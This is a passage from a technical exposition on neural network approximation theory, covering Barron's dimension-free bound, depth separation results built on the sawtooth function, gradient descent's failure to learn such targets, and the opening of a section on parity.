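Each scaled wave varies in only one direction, so a staircase of threshold neurons can approximate it, as in the hand-built network. The wave is zero at the centre of the ball, and its rises and falls between the centre and either edge add up to at most rC, so the heights of all the steps add up to at most 2rC. The staircase is therefore a weighted average of single steps, each of height 2rC or −2rC. If the heights add up to less than 2rC, the remaining weight goes to a step of height zero. A weighted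 average of such averages is also a weighted average of single steps, so one can approximate f(x) − f(0) as closely as desired. Mathematicians call such an average, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, a convex combination.

We now draw n of these steps independently, each with a probability equal to its weight, and average them. At any input x, the expected value of one draw is f(x) − f(0), and its variance is at most (2rC)², because a draw always lies between −2rC and 2rC. Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, so the expected squared error at x is at most (2rC)²/n. The same bound holds for the average over all x. Since random choices of n steps have a mean squared error within this bound on average, at least one choice must meet it. Adding the constant f(0) and replacing the steps by very steep sigmoids gives the network in the theorem.

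Barron credits the sampling argument to the mathematician Bernard Maurey. It works for the same reason that an opinion poll's accuracy depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the country's population. In the example with C = 5, the network is a sum of 10,000 steps, each 0.001 high.

We can't use this argument to find the network unless we know the Fourier transform of f, which is needed to draw the neurons. Barron also describes a method, based on a lemma by Lee Jones, that adds one neuron at a time and never changes the input weights of the earlier ones. It keeps the 1/n rate as long as each new neuron is nearly the best available. But the search for such a neuron has many local minima, and Barron knew of no algorithm that provably finds one in time polynomial in d.

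### The curse of dimensionality

Researchers call the exponential growth of cost with the number of inputs the curse of dimensionality. The grid construction in the previous section suffers from it, and so do most traditional methods of approximation. These methods choose n functions in advance, for instance polynomials or sine waves, and adjust only their coefficients. Barron proved that whichever n functions people choose, some function with a constant of at most C has an average error on the unit cube of at least

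κ × (C/d) × n^(−1/d),

where κ is a fixed positive number. With ten inputs, lowering this bound by a factor of 10 takes 10¹⁰ times as many functions. The bound for networks falls by a factor of 10 with 100 times as many neurons.

A limited set of fixed functions can't approximate every slow wave well because there are too many of them. With 100 inputs, there are 176,851 waves of the form cos(2πk·x) in which k is a list of non-negative whole numbers adding up to at most 3. These waves are orthogonal, so none of them helps to approximate another. Any 88,000 fixed functions capture, on average, less than half of the squared size of these waves. For at least one wave, even the best combination of the fixed functions has a mean squared error of at least 1/4. A network with adjustable neurons has to match only one wave at a time and can line up all its neurons in that wave's direction, so about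 1,200 threshold neurons are enough to stay within 0.01 of the wave everywhere on the cube. Networks that train only their output weights can't realign their neurons, so the lower bound applies to them too.

Adjustable neurons don't remove the curse of dimensionality for smooth functions in general. In 1989 Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved that approximating all functions of d inputs with bounded derivatives up to some order s, to within an error of ε, requires at least on the order of ε^(−d/s) parameters. This holds for any method in which the parameters depend continuously on the target function. With s = 2, ε = 0.1 and 20 inputs, the bound is on the order of 10¹⁰ parameters.

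Some deep ReLU networks have a better exponent, but only because their weights change discontinuously with the target function. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Mao and Xu, 2026) reviews constructions that need only about ε^(−d/(2s)) weights, or 10⁵ in the same example. But the weights must be extremely precise. In Mao and Xu's analysis, the number of bits per weight grows with the square of the number of weights, which more than cancels the saving. They also show that any method needs at least order ε^(−d/s) bits in total.

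Barron's theorem is consistent with these lower bounds because it covers a smaller class of functions. C is finite on every ball if the function has continuous derivatives up to order d/2 + 2, rounded down. For CIFAR photographs, which have 3,072 inputs, this condition requires continuous derivatives up to order 1,538. Mao and Xu conclude that error rates without d in the exponent come mainly from restricting the class of functions, not from any superiority of neural networks. They show, for instance, that networks with fixed hidden neurons achieve an equally good rate on functions with slightly more than d/2 derivatives.

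This criticism is fair when networks on Barron's class are compared with traditional methods on a larger class. But Barron's lower bound compares both on the same class, and there adjustable neurons have an advantage over fixed functions. They have this advantage in approximating functions such as a single wave or step in an unknown direction.

### How the dimension comes back

The number of inputs, d, can still affect the bound through C. For the bell-shaped function e^(−|x|²/2), the Fourier transform is the probability density of d independent standard normal variables. C is the average Euclidean length of a vector of these variables, which is at most √d. On a ball of radius 1, the bound (2rC)²/n is therefore at most 4d/n. With 3,072 inputs, a mean squared error of 0.01 requires at most about 1.2 million neurons, which is large but feasible.

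The bell shape is an unusually favourable case among radial functions, which depend only on the distance |x| from the centre. A radial function contains waves in every direction, and the number of directions to cover grows very quickly with d. In polar coordinates, the integral for C contains the factor |ω|ᵈ. Unless the Fourier transform shrinks very fast as |ω| grows, C grows exponentially with d, and so does the number of neurons in the bound.

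Barron (1994) notes in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* that many products of one-variable functions have the same problem. Multiplying functions of different inputs multiplies the total sizes of their waves. If the wave sizes in each factor add up to 4/3, those in a product of 100 factors add up to (4/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹².

The radius can also depend on d. If every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, the corners of the cube of CIFAR images are about 27.7 from its centre. For a function with C = 5, the bound then gives 768 times as many neurons as on a ball of radius 1, or about 7.7 million for a mean squared error of 0.01. The number of neurons grows only in proportion to d through the radius, which is much less serious than C growing exponentially with d.

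For radial functions, Barron suggested giving the network the square of each input as an extra input. The squared distance |x|² is then a sum of inputs, and a radial function depends only on that sum. Its constant, computed in the new inputs, need not grow with d, so the function is hard only for a network that must compute it without squaring the inputs first.

### How the network should grow with the data

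The 1993 theorem compares the network with f itself, but people who train a network have only N examples. In the 1994 paper, Barron showed that the expected mean squared error of a trained network is at most of order

C²/n + (nd/N) log N.

The first term is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error. The network has roughly nd weights, so the second term is the number of weights per example, multiplied by a logarithm. Adding neurons makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The two are equal when

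n ≈ C √(N / (d log N)),

and the bound is then of order C √((d/N) log N). The best number of neurons therefore grows slightly more slowly than the square root of the number of examples.

For example, if the unknown constant factors are 1, C = 5, and there are ten inputs, then with a million examples the best n is about 425 and the bound is about 0.12. With 100 million examples, n rises to about 3,700 and the bound falls to about 0.014. A network of 10,000 neurons trained on a million examples would have an estimation term of 1.4, far more than the reduction in approximation error from the extra neurons. In practice, the error of such networks is often much lower than the bound. Jiao and colleagues review bounds based on weight size, which are one attempt to explain why.

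Barron's rate compares well with the best possible rate for functions with s bounded derivatives, which is N^(−2s/(2s+d)) for N examples and d inputs. At that rate, with s = 2 and d = 100, halving the mean squared error takes 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times as many examples, compared with a little more than four times as many under Barron's bound.

The labels may contain noise, as long as they stay within a known range. The function f is then the training target T, so the theorem doesn't cover specification error. It also assumes there is no optimisation error. The bound is for the network with the lowest sample loss among all those on a fine grid of allowed weights, and Barron gives no efficient way to find that network. C doesn't need to be known in advance, because Barron proves a bound of the same order for a procedure that adds a complexity penalty to the sample loss and chooses n from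 the data.

### Barron spaces and sharper rates

A function with a large C isn't necessarily hard to approximate. A single ReLU neuron computes max(0, x₁) exactly, but its C is infinite because the function has a kink, and every function with a finite C has a continuous gradient.

Later researchers developed two families of functions from Barron's work, and Mao and Xu define both. The spectral Barron space keeps the Fourier transform but replaces the factor |ω| with (1 + |ω|²)^(s/2), so s sets how much weight high frequencies get. The other family, usually just called the Barron space, is built from all weighted averages of neurons with a fixed activation and normalised input weights, together with the limits of such averages. The Barron norm of f is the smallest factor by which one of these averages or limits must be scaled to produce f. Maurey's sampling argument applies directly, because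 it needs only a weighted average of neurons. In the ReLU version, max(0, x₁) has a norm of at most 1.

In Barron's theorem, the average error with n neurons falls like n^(−1/2). For ReLU networks with d inputs, on the corresponding Barron space, Mao and Xu give a rate of n^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) and report that this exponent is the best possible. With ten inputs, the exponent improves from 0.5 to 0.65, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 35 times as many neurons instead of 100. With 3,072 inputs, it improves only to 0.5005. *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) sets the sharper rates aside because the gain is so small when there are many inputs.

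The bound also depends on a constant that multiplies the rate. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the constants in such results may depend on the number of inputs, and that Siegel and Xu's proof of the sharp rate gives no tractable constant. The constant can therefore be enormous even when the rate looks independent of dimension.

Liao, Ming and Yu (2025), in *Sharp uniform approximation for spectral Barron functions by deep neural networks*, relax the smoothness condition from s = 1 to s = 1/2 and still get the n^(−1/2) rate, with constants that do not depend on the dimension. They also show that extra layers can compensate for lower smoothness. If a network has L hidden layers and sL is at most 1/2, the error falls like the network's size to the power −sL. For s = 1/8, one hidden layer gives an exponent of −1/8, and four give −1/2. Their lower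 bounds match these rates up to a logarithmic factor.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of the Barron space for deep networks. *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* lists several competing definitions and describes these spaces as less well understood than those for shallow networks.

### Smooth functions or functions built from parts

Image classifiers have thousands of inputs and work well with millions or billions of weights. If the lower bound of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli applied to them, they would need vastly more weights. So the functions they approximate can't be arbitrary smooth functions on the whole cube of possible inputs.

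This argument shows that some helpful structure exists but doesn't identify it. The structure may be in the inputs rather than the function. The lower bounds concern inputs spread over the whole cube, while photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) considers two ways to ease the curse of dimensionality: inputs that lie on a lower-dimensional surface, and functions composed of simpler ones.

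Smoothness in Barron's sense is another candidate. Hoogland's essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* gives some reasons to believe in it: slow trends often matter more than fast fluctuations in natural data, and ReLU networks tend to fit slow waves more readily than fast ones. But Hoogland also reports that researchers removed this tendency by changing the activation function or the input encoding, and that accuracy on some image tasks improved. Shallow networks show the tendency too, so it can't explain why deep networks do better.

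Hoogland also objects that Barron's bound is weaker than it looks because C grows exponentially with the number of inputs. C does grow that fast for many functions, but not all, as the bell-shaped function shows. Nobody knows how large C is for a function that decides, say, whether a picture contains a cat. Sutherland likewise leaves open whether the functions people care about need the enormous weights of the universal constructions.

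Hoogland favours the view that real tasks break down into small steps. *Position* (2025) makes this precise with compositional sparsity, which means that a function is a network of simpler functions with only a few inputs each. Suppose a function of 16 inputs combines them in pairs, then combines the eight results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. This takes 15 functions of two inputs each. With ten cells per side, a grid for each of these functions has 100 cells, which makes 1,500 in total, while a single grid for all 16 inputs has 10¹⁶. The errors add up over only four levels, provided that later functions don't magnify them. For such functions, *Position* gives a complexity of order dε⁻² for deep networks whose wiring matches the composition, compared with ε⁻ᵈ for networks with one hidden layer.

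Composition also reduces the amount of data needed. In *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, the rate at which the error falls with more examples depends on the largest number of inputs to any one part of the composition, instead of on d. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito, 2026) proves bounds on approximation and prediction error that also avoid the curse of dimensionality, for networks whose weights are limited in size.

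Some direct evidence for this view comes from inside trained networks. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections in an image classifier and found that its car detector receives input from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. This supports the idea that the network's own computation has parts, but it doesn't prove that every good approximation must have them.

The two views overlap. Barron argued for the 1993 class of functions partly on the grounds that sums, products and certain compositions of functions in the class stay in the class, and that functions in science and engineering are often built up in this way. But each multiplication can increase C, and over many multiplications the increase can be exponential, as in the product of 100 factors. A network with one hidden layer can therefore handle a few such operations but not a long chain of them. The compositional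 bounds also need each part to be reasonably smooth, so the structure is better described as smooth parts combined in several steps than as smoothness or composition alone.

The main weakness of the compositional view is that it includes so many functions. According to *Position*, every function that a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse, and a deep network of polynomial size can approximate it. These functions include parity (whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd), which small networks can compute exactly but gradient descent fails to learn. Composition can explain why a small enough network exists, but the target needs some further property for training to find that network.

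## The sawtooth function, which deep networks represent cheaply and gradient descent does not learn

Like parity, the sawtooth is a function that a small network can compute exactly but gradient descent fails to learn. It has only one input, and its graph is a zigzag line. A deep network produces it by repeatedly applying one small function to its own output.

### Forty neurons or a million

The small function is the tent map, which takes two ReLUs:

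h(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2).

The graph of h is a tent: h rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls in a straight line back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Applying h twice gives two tents, because the inner h passes through every value from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and through the same values in reverse on the second, and the outer h traces a full tent each time. Each further application doubles the number of tents. After k applications, the graph has 2ᵏ straight pieces, and a network needs only k hidden layers of two ReLUs each to compute it.

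A network with one hidden layer needs far more neurons to represent the sawtooth when k is large. With a single input, each ReLU adds at most one bend to the graph, so N ReLUs give at most N + 1 straight pieces. For k = 20, the sawtooth has 1,048,576 pieces, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,048,575 neurons, compared with 40 for the deep network.

Depths in between are possible too. Twenty applications of h are the same as ten applications followed by another ten, and one layer of 1,024 ReLUs can compute ten applications at once (one ReLU that switches on at zero and one for each of the 1,023 turning points). The same trick gives these sizes:

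| Hidden layers | ReLUs per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 |

Most of the saving comes from the second hidden layer, and beyond ten layers there is none.

*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) shows that adding two piecewise-linear functions gives at most the sum of their numbers of pieces, while composing them can give the product. A network with l hidden layers of m ReLUs therefore has at most (2m)ˡ pieces along a line, a bound that grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

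### From counting pieces to a bound on the error

A network with too few pieces can't equal the sawtooth, but it might still come close. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, ruled this out:

*For every k ≥ 1 and every number of inputs d ≥ 1, there is a function f, computed by a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons in total, such that every ReLU network g with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ neurons has an average absolute error ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx of at least 1/64 on the unit cube.*

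The function f applies the tent map k³ + 4 times to the first input and ignores the others. Telgarsky's version of the map uses a third ReLU to keep the output at zero outside the interval from 0 to 1, so each application takes three neurons in two layers.

The proof counts how often each function crosses the height 1/2. Take the sawtooth with k = 20 and a network g with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs. Each straight piece of the sawtooth crosses 1/2 once, which divides the line into 1,048,577 intervals where the sawtooth is alternately below and above 1/2. The network has at most 1,001 pieces, each of which crosses 1/2 at most once, so it has at most 1,002 such intervals. Within each of these, g stays on one side of 1/2 while the sawtooth changes sides about a thousand times on average. Even allowing for the few sawtooth intervals that the crossings of g cut in two, g is therefore on the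 wrong side for the whole interval in at least 49.9% of them.

Where g is on the wrong side of 1/2, its distance from the sawtooth is at least the sawtooth's distance from 1/2. The sawtooth and the line at 1/2 enclose one small triangle per interval, and the triangles have a total area of 1/4. Half of them add up to about 1/8, so the average error of g is at least about 1/8. A network that always outputs 1/2 has an average error of 1/4, so a thousand neurons can at best about halve that error.

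The theorem uses k³ applications because it also covers neurons that compute maxima or polynomials, and the degrees of polynomials multiply from layer to layer. For ReLU networks, k² applications are enough. Zhao gives a version in which the deep network has depth and size of order L², and every network with at most L layers and 2ᴸ neurons has an error of at least 1/32.

Telgarsky's own version rules out shallow networks with up to 2ᵏ neurons, which first exceeds the deep network's 3k³ + 12 neurons at k = 13. The deep network then has 4,402 layers and 6,603 neurons, and the theorem rules out networks with up to 13 layers and 8,192 neurons. For smaller k, the theorem doesn't rule out a shallow network with fewer neurons than the deep one.

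Telgarsky also proved that such functions are rare. If points are labeled by coin toss, and there are somewhat more of them than an architecture's number of weights times the square of its number of layers, then with high probability every network with that architecture mislabels at least a quarter of them. This holds for deep and shallow architectures alike. Depth lets networks represent only a few very intricate patterns, including the sawtooth.

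### One hidden layer against two

With k = 20, the sawtooth's slope is about a million, so moving the input by a millionth can take the output from 0 to 1. Other theorems use less steep functions of many inputs to show that adding a single layer can remove the need for exponentially many neurons.

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved that for every large enough input dimension d, there is an input distribution and a function g that a network with two hidden layers and width of order d^(19/4) can compute. A network with one hidden layer needs width exponential in d to approximate g with mean squared error below a fixed constant. The theorem holds for weights of any size and nearly all activations in use.

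Their function is approximately radial. Barron handled radial functions by supplying the square of each input, but a network with two hidden layers can compute the squares itself. The first layer approximates x₁², x₂² and so on, the weights between the layers add these up to |x|², and the second layer applies a function to that sum.

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron's output varies in only one direction, so its Fourier transform lies on a single line through the origin. Weighting by the input distribution thickens each line into a tube. The transform of g is spread over all directions, and much of it is far from the origin, where each tube covers an exponentially small share of the directions. Covering the transform of g therefore takes exponentially many tubes, one per neuron.

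*Depth Separation for Neural Networks* (Daniely, 2017) gives a shorter proof for an explicit function, sin(πd³ x·x′), where the inputs x and x′ are unit vectors, each uniformly distributed on the sphere. With one hidden layer and weights of at most 2ᵈ, even a rough approximation requires a number of neurons that grows like 2 to the power d log d. With two hidden layers, a width of 16πd⁵/ε keeps the worst-case error below ε. This width is polynomial in d, but it is already about 50 million for d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

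Both functions oscillate more and more as d grows, so it wasn't clear whether the number of inputs or the oscillation made them hard. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, point out that rescaling can trade steepness against accuracy. When they rescaled the earlier functions to have bounded slopes on inputs of about unit length, Eldan and Shamir's lower bound on the error shrank to order d⁻⁵ and Daniely's to order d⁻³. With a thousand inputs, errors that small would rarely matter. The paper then gives a function with a bounded slope on the unit ball that a network with one hidden layer can't approximate to an error below 0.05 without exponential width or exponentially large weights.

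The input distribution in that result is unusual, with most of its probability close to exponentially many separate points. This seems unavoidable. Safran and colleagues cite a theorem by Daniel Hsu and others that one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any function of bounded slope to any fixed accuracy when inputs are uniform on the cube. *Depth separation beyond radial functions* (Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2021) proves that one hidden layer of polynomial width can also match, to within any fixed error, deep networks whose weights and inputs stay bounded as d grows. This second result does not cover the two-layer network of Safran and colleagues, because its weights may grow with d. An exponential advantage for depth therefore requires something in the problem to be extreme, such as the slopes, the weights, the accuracy or the distribution.

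### The barrier at greater depths

For years nobody could prove a similar separation between, for example, three hidden layers and four. Vardi and Shamir (2020) explained part of the difficulty in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*. They include the output layer when counting depth, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2. Suppose that, for some k of at least 4, someone finds a function that small networks of depth k can't approximate but small networks of some larger fixed depth can. Under mild conditions on the function and the input distribution, this would also separate depth k − 2 from larger depths for threshold circuits, which are networks whose inputs, neurons and outputs are all 0 or 1.

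Computer scientists have tried for decades to prove such results for threshold circuits. For k = 4 or 5, proving the neural network result would settle a long-standing open problem. From k = 6 on, there is a further obstacle, because Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that most known proof techniques can't establish such lower bounds if pseudorandom functions exist, and most cryptographers believe they do.

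The connection comes from Vardi and Shamir's method for converting any small network of depth k, however large its weights, into a small network of depth 3k + 3 with moderate weights, in which most of the layers form a threshold circuit. If a shallower circuit could compute the same function, the whole network could be shallower too, so a function that needs a deep network yields a circuit that needs its depth. The link is more direct when the network's inputs and outputs are already binary. As *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) explains, a fixed number of ReLUs can simulate a threshold neuron, so a limit on what ReLU networks can compute also applies to threshold circuits.

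Vardi and Shamir also showed that the known examples could not be extended, because all of them were radial, depended on a single input, or could be reduced to one of these forms. For such functions, networks of a fixed depth greater than 3 are no more powerful than networks of depth 3.

*Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) avoids the barrier by dropping one of its conditions. For every fixed k ≥ 2, the paper constructs a function with slope at most 1 and values between 0 and 1. A network of depth k + 1 and width of order d⁴ computes this function exactly, but every network of depth k and width up to 2ᵈ/(2d(k − 1)) approximates it with a mean squared error of at least 1/24. For d = 50 and k = 3, that width is more than five trillion.

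Vardi and Shamir assume that most inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, but Safran's distribution places all of them at an exponential distance. Shrinking the inputs to ordinary size would make the function exponentially steep, like the sawtooth. It is still unknown whether a separation holds when both distances and slopes are moderate. For larger k, a proof would have to overcome the circuit barrier or relax one of its other conditions. Safran also separates depth 4 from depth 3 on the unit cube, using a function whose slope is only of order √d, but that lower bound applies only to networks that match the function exactly.

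### What gradient descent does with the sawtooth

All of these theorems compare the sizes of networks that represent or approximate particular constructed functions, and none involves training. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) nevertheless says that such results provide "solid theoretical justification for the use of deep architectures". They would do so only if training could find the small deep networks, and a theorem shows that gradient descent does not learn the sawtooth.

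*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) considers a sequence of targets f₁, f₂, f₃, …, each more complicated than the last, with labels of 1 or −1. Under the hinge loss it uses, max(0, 1 − label × prediction), a network that always outputs 0 has a loss of exactly 1. A family of networks *weakly approximates* the targets if there is a polynomial p such that, for every n, some member of the family has an expected loss of at most 1 − 1/p(n) on fₙ.

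This is a weak requirement. If p(n) = n² and n = 50, a loss of 0.9996 meets it, and a network that outputs only 1 and −1 achieves that loss if it is right 50.02% of the time.

Their theorem concerns what happens when even this is impossible for three-layer networks, which have two hidden layers:

*Fix the number of inputs d, let the inputs be uniform on the unit cube, and let α(n) grow faster than every polynomial. Suppose that every three-layer ReLU network of width up to 2d·α(n)ᵈ has an expected loss of at least 1 − 1/α(n) on fₙ. Take any model with p(n) weights, where p is a polynomial, and a regular starting point. Then T + 1 steps of gradient descent with step size η lower its expected loss by at most*

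21 L²C² max(1, η²) √(d·p(n)) T² / α(n).

Here C is the largest absolute value of the targets, which is 1 for these labels. "Regular" means that three bounds hold within some radius of at least 1/n around the starting weights. The output changes at a rate of at most L as the weights change, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is at most L, and that derivative changes at a rate of at most L as the input changes. Malach and colleagues show that a deep network with smooth activations and a standard random initialisation meets these conditions with high probability, with L of order d.

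If the number of steps, the step size and L grow at most polynomially with n, the numerator grows polynomially and the denominator grows faster. So for large n the loss stays close to its starting value, no matter how deep the trained network is.

Each component of the gradient measures how well fₙ correlates with the sensitivity of the network's output to one weight, which is a function of the input. Near a regular starting point, that function isn't steep, so a wide enough three-layer network can approximate it using a grid. If fₙ had a noticeable correlation with it, the three-layer network would weakly approximate fₙ. So if no three-layer network can weakly approximate fₙ, every component of the gradient must be tiny.

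For the sawtooth, Malach and colleagues use a version with labels. Let fₙ(x) be 1 if the nth binary digit of the first input is 0, and −1 if it is 1. The label changes 2ⁿ − 1 times between 0 and 1. A deep network can produce it by shifting the input slightly, applying the tent map n times and checking whether the result is above 1/2. Shallow networks have too few pieces to follow it. In a network with at most √n layers of width p, the loss is at least

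1 − 2^√n (2p)^√n / 2ⁿ.

For n = 400 and p = 1,000, this is within 2⁻¹⁶⁰ of 1, so even 20 layers are useless.

With one input, the gradient can also be bounded directly. If the network's outputs lie between −1 and 1, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to a weight is minus the average of fₙ(x)s(x), where s(x) is the sensitivity of the output to that weight. The labels alternate between 1 and −1 on neighbouring intervals of length 2⁻ⁿ. If s has Lipschitz constant L, it changes by at most L × 2⁻ⁿ between points 2⁻ⁿ apart, so the contributions from neighbouring intervals nearly cancel, and the average is at most L/2ⁿ⁺¹ in absolute value.

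If n = 50 and L = 10, every component of the gradient is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. With a step size of 1, a million steps move each weight by less than 5 × 10⁻⁹. If the network has 10,000 weights, its output changes by less than 0.00001 at every input, although about 100 correctly set ReLUs would be enough to get the labels right. The obstacle appears as n grows. For n = 20, the same calculation allows weights to move by several units in a million steps, so it doesn't rule out learning.

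This failure is optimisation error, as defined at the start. The approximation error is negligible because the deep network can represent the target. There is no estimation error because gradient descent here uses the exact gradient of the expected loss, as if it had unlimited data. The labels are also correct. If training started at the right weights, it would stay there, but from an ordinary random start the gradient does not lead towards them.

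The rule is easy to find with a program built on the assumption that the label depends on one of the first 100 binary digits. The program could check each digit against 20 examples, and almost certainly only the right one would match them all. Without that assumption, the labels look random. There are about 10¹⁵ intervals when n = 50, so a million random examples would almost never include two from the same interval.

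### How far the negative result reaches

Malach and colleagues call a function "truly deep" if shallow networks can't even weakly approximate it. They conclude that essentially no such function is efficiently learnable, but their theorem for gradient descent is narrower than this conclusion.

The theorem holds for the exact gradient and, with further assumptions, for gradients with added noise. It doesn't extend to stochastic gradient descent on individual examples. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed that stochastic gradient descent with batches of one example can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if the network is designed to do so. A general impossibility proof would therefore have to rely on unproven assumptions, such as those of cryptography. The theorem also excludes ReLU activations in the trained network because their derivatives are discontinuous, though Malach and colleagues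 believe the proof can be adapted. Rescaling the tiny gradients to a normal size doesn't help much in practice, since a computer with finite precision can't distinguish them from zero.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem can apply only to targets whose slopes grow faster than any polynomial. The number of inputs is fixed, and the three-layer networks are allowed enough width to approximate any function that isn't extremely steep. Malach and colleagues say themselves that the steepness makes these targets unlearnable. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can't learn the sawtooth, but not that it fails on every function that needs depth. In particular, the theorem doesn't cover the functions of Eldan and Shamir or of Daniely, which one hidden layer seems able to approximate weakly.

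### Functions that need depth and can be learned

Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, found a function of this intermediate kind that gradient descent does learn. The target is a ball indicator, which equals 1 when |x| is at most a radius λ between 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise. The network has one hidden layer of smooth neurons and clips their weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping is a second non-linear step, and it makes the target much easier to approximate because the sum only has to be at least 1 inside the ball and at most 0 outside, except in a thin shell around the boundary.

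For certain radial input distributions, gradient descent provably reaches any desired accuracy with high probability, using a number of neurons, examples and steps that is polynomial in d and in the inverse of the error. Without the clipping, no efficient algorithm can return a network with one hidden layer whose mean squared error is below a constant times d⁻⁴. For a second distribution, confined to a bounded region, standard gradient descent on such a network can't efficiently reduce the error below a constant.

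This is a separation in what training achieves, but in a simple setting where the hidden neurons are random and fixed, so gradient descent trains only the weights of the last sum. The first lower bound is also very small when there are many inputs. With d = 100, it is a constant times 10⁻⁸. Safran and Lee mention earlier experiments in which fully trained networks with two hidden layers learned ball indicators better than networks with one, even when the shallower networks had many more weights.

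Depth can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) allow unlimited width and constrain the sum of the squared weights. The learner looks for a network that fits the examples well and keeps this sum small. For a family of functions on pairs of d-dimensional unit vectors, a learner with two hidden layers needs a number of examples polynomial in d, while a learner with one hidden layer needs exponentially many to get below a constant error.

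The shallow learner fails because one hidden layer needs exponentially large weights to approximate the true function, as Daniely's lower bound on width and the sampling argument from Barron's proof together imply. Some other function fits the examples with much smaller weights, and the learner returns that one until there are enough examples to rule it out. If one hidden layer can learn a function in this way from polynomially many examples, so can two.

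Parkinson and colleagues assume that the learner finds the best trade-off between fit and weight size, so their result concerns estimation error and leaves open whether gradient descent would find that trade-off.

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, July 2026) gave the first separation that includes training for networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs. Each input is 1 or −1, and the target is a weighted sum of several levels. With eight inputs, the first level is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈, the second is x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈, and the third is the product of all eight. The weights make each level contribute equally to the target's average square.

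The network learns one layer at a time. With 1,024 inputs, the target has ten levels. The first layer can test all 523,776 pairs of inputs against the data and keep the 512 products that occur in the target. Each later layer combines products that earlier layers kept. The network never searches through all 2¹⁰²⁴ possible products, and the number of examples and the running time stay polynomial.

Networks of any fixed depth and polynomial width have an error of at least 1/4 on such targets when d is large enough, provided their activations are smooth and their weight matrices don't amplify their inputs too much. A low-degree polynomial can approximate such a network, but at least a third of the target's average square comes from products of √d or more inputs.

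Both halves of the result have limits. The network's layers are designed to form products, and it is trained by layer-by-layer coordinate descent, which people don't normally use. The lower bound applies only at enormous sizes. For two hidden layers, the stated conditions allow a weight matrix to double the length of its input only when d exceeds 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

This target is also consistent with the pattern that Malach and colleagues describe, because a shallow network can partly approximate it. When the inputs are 1 or −1, x₁x₂ equals |x₁ + x₂| − 1, which takes two ReLUs. With 1,024 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs can compute the whole first level, which lowers the mean squared error from 1 to 0.9. Training can find the first level because pairs of inputs correlate with the labels, and each level makes the next one easier to find. Without the lower levels, the target would be only the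 product of all the inputs, the parity function, which is uncorrelated with any product of fewer inputs.

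## The parity function, which small networks compute exactly and gradient descent fails to find

A string of bits has even parity if it contains an even number of ones, and odd parity otherwise. In the version that learning theorists study, the label depends on only some of the bits, and the learner doesn't know which. A coin toss for each of the n positions decides whether that position belongs to a subset S. The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the label is 1 if the bits in S have even parity and −1 if they have odd parity. For example, if n = 5 and S contains positions 1, 3 and 4, the string 10110 has three ones in S, so its label is −1. Flipping a single bit changes the label exactly when its position is in S.

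In this section, n is the number of bits and N is the number of training examples. The n bits have 2ⁿ possible subsets, so with 30 bits the learner has to pick one function from about 1.07 billion.

### Thirty ReLUs for thirty bits

Let s be the number of ones in S. A network has to turn s into 0 when it is even and 1 when it is odd, and this zigzag does so:

s − 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2) − 2 max(0, s − 3) + …

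The line first rises with slope 1, and each further term reverses its direction at the next whole number. For a subset of three bits, three terms are enough:

| Ones in S | s | −2 max(0, s − 1) | +2 max(0, s − 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

Since s is never negative, it equals max(0, s), so every term is a ReLU. A subset of k bits takes k ReLUs, so n ReLUs are enough for any subset. Every neuron has an input weight of 1 on the bits in S and 0 on the others. The label is 1 minus twice the total. Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026), in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds*, prove the same count of n ReLUs for inputs coded as 1 and −1.

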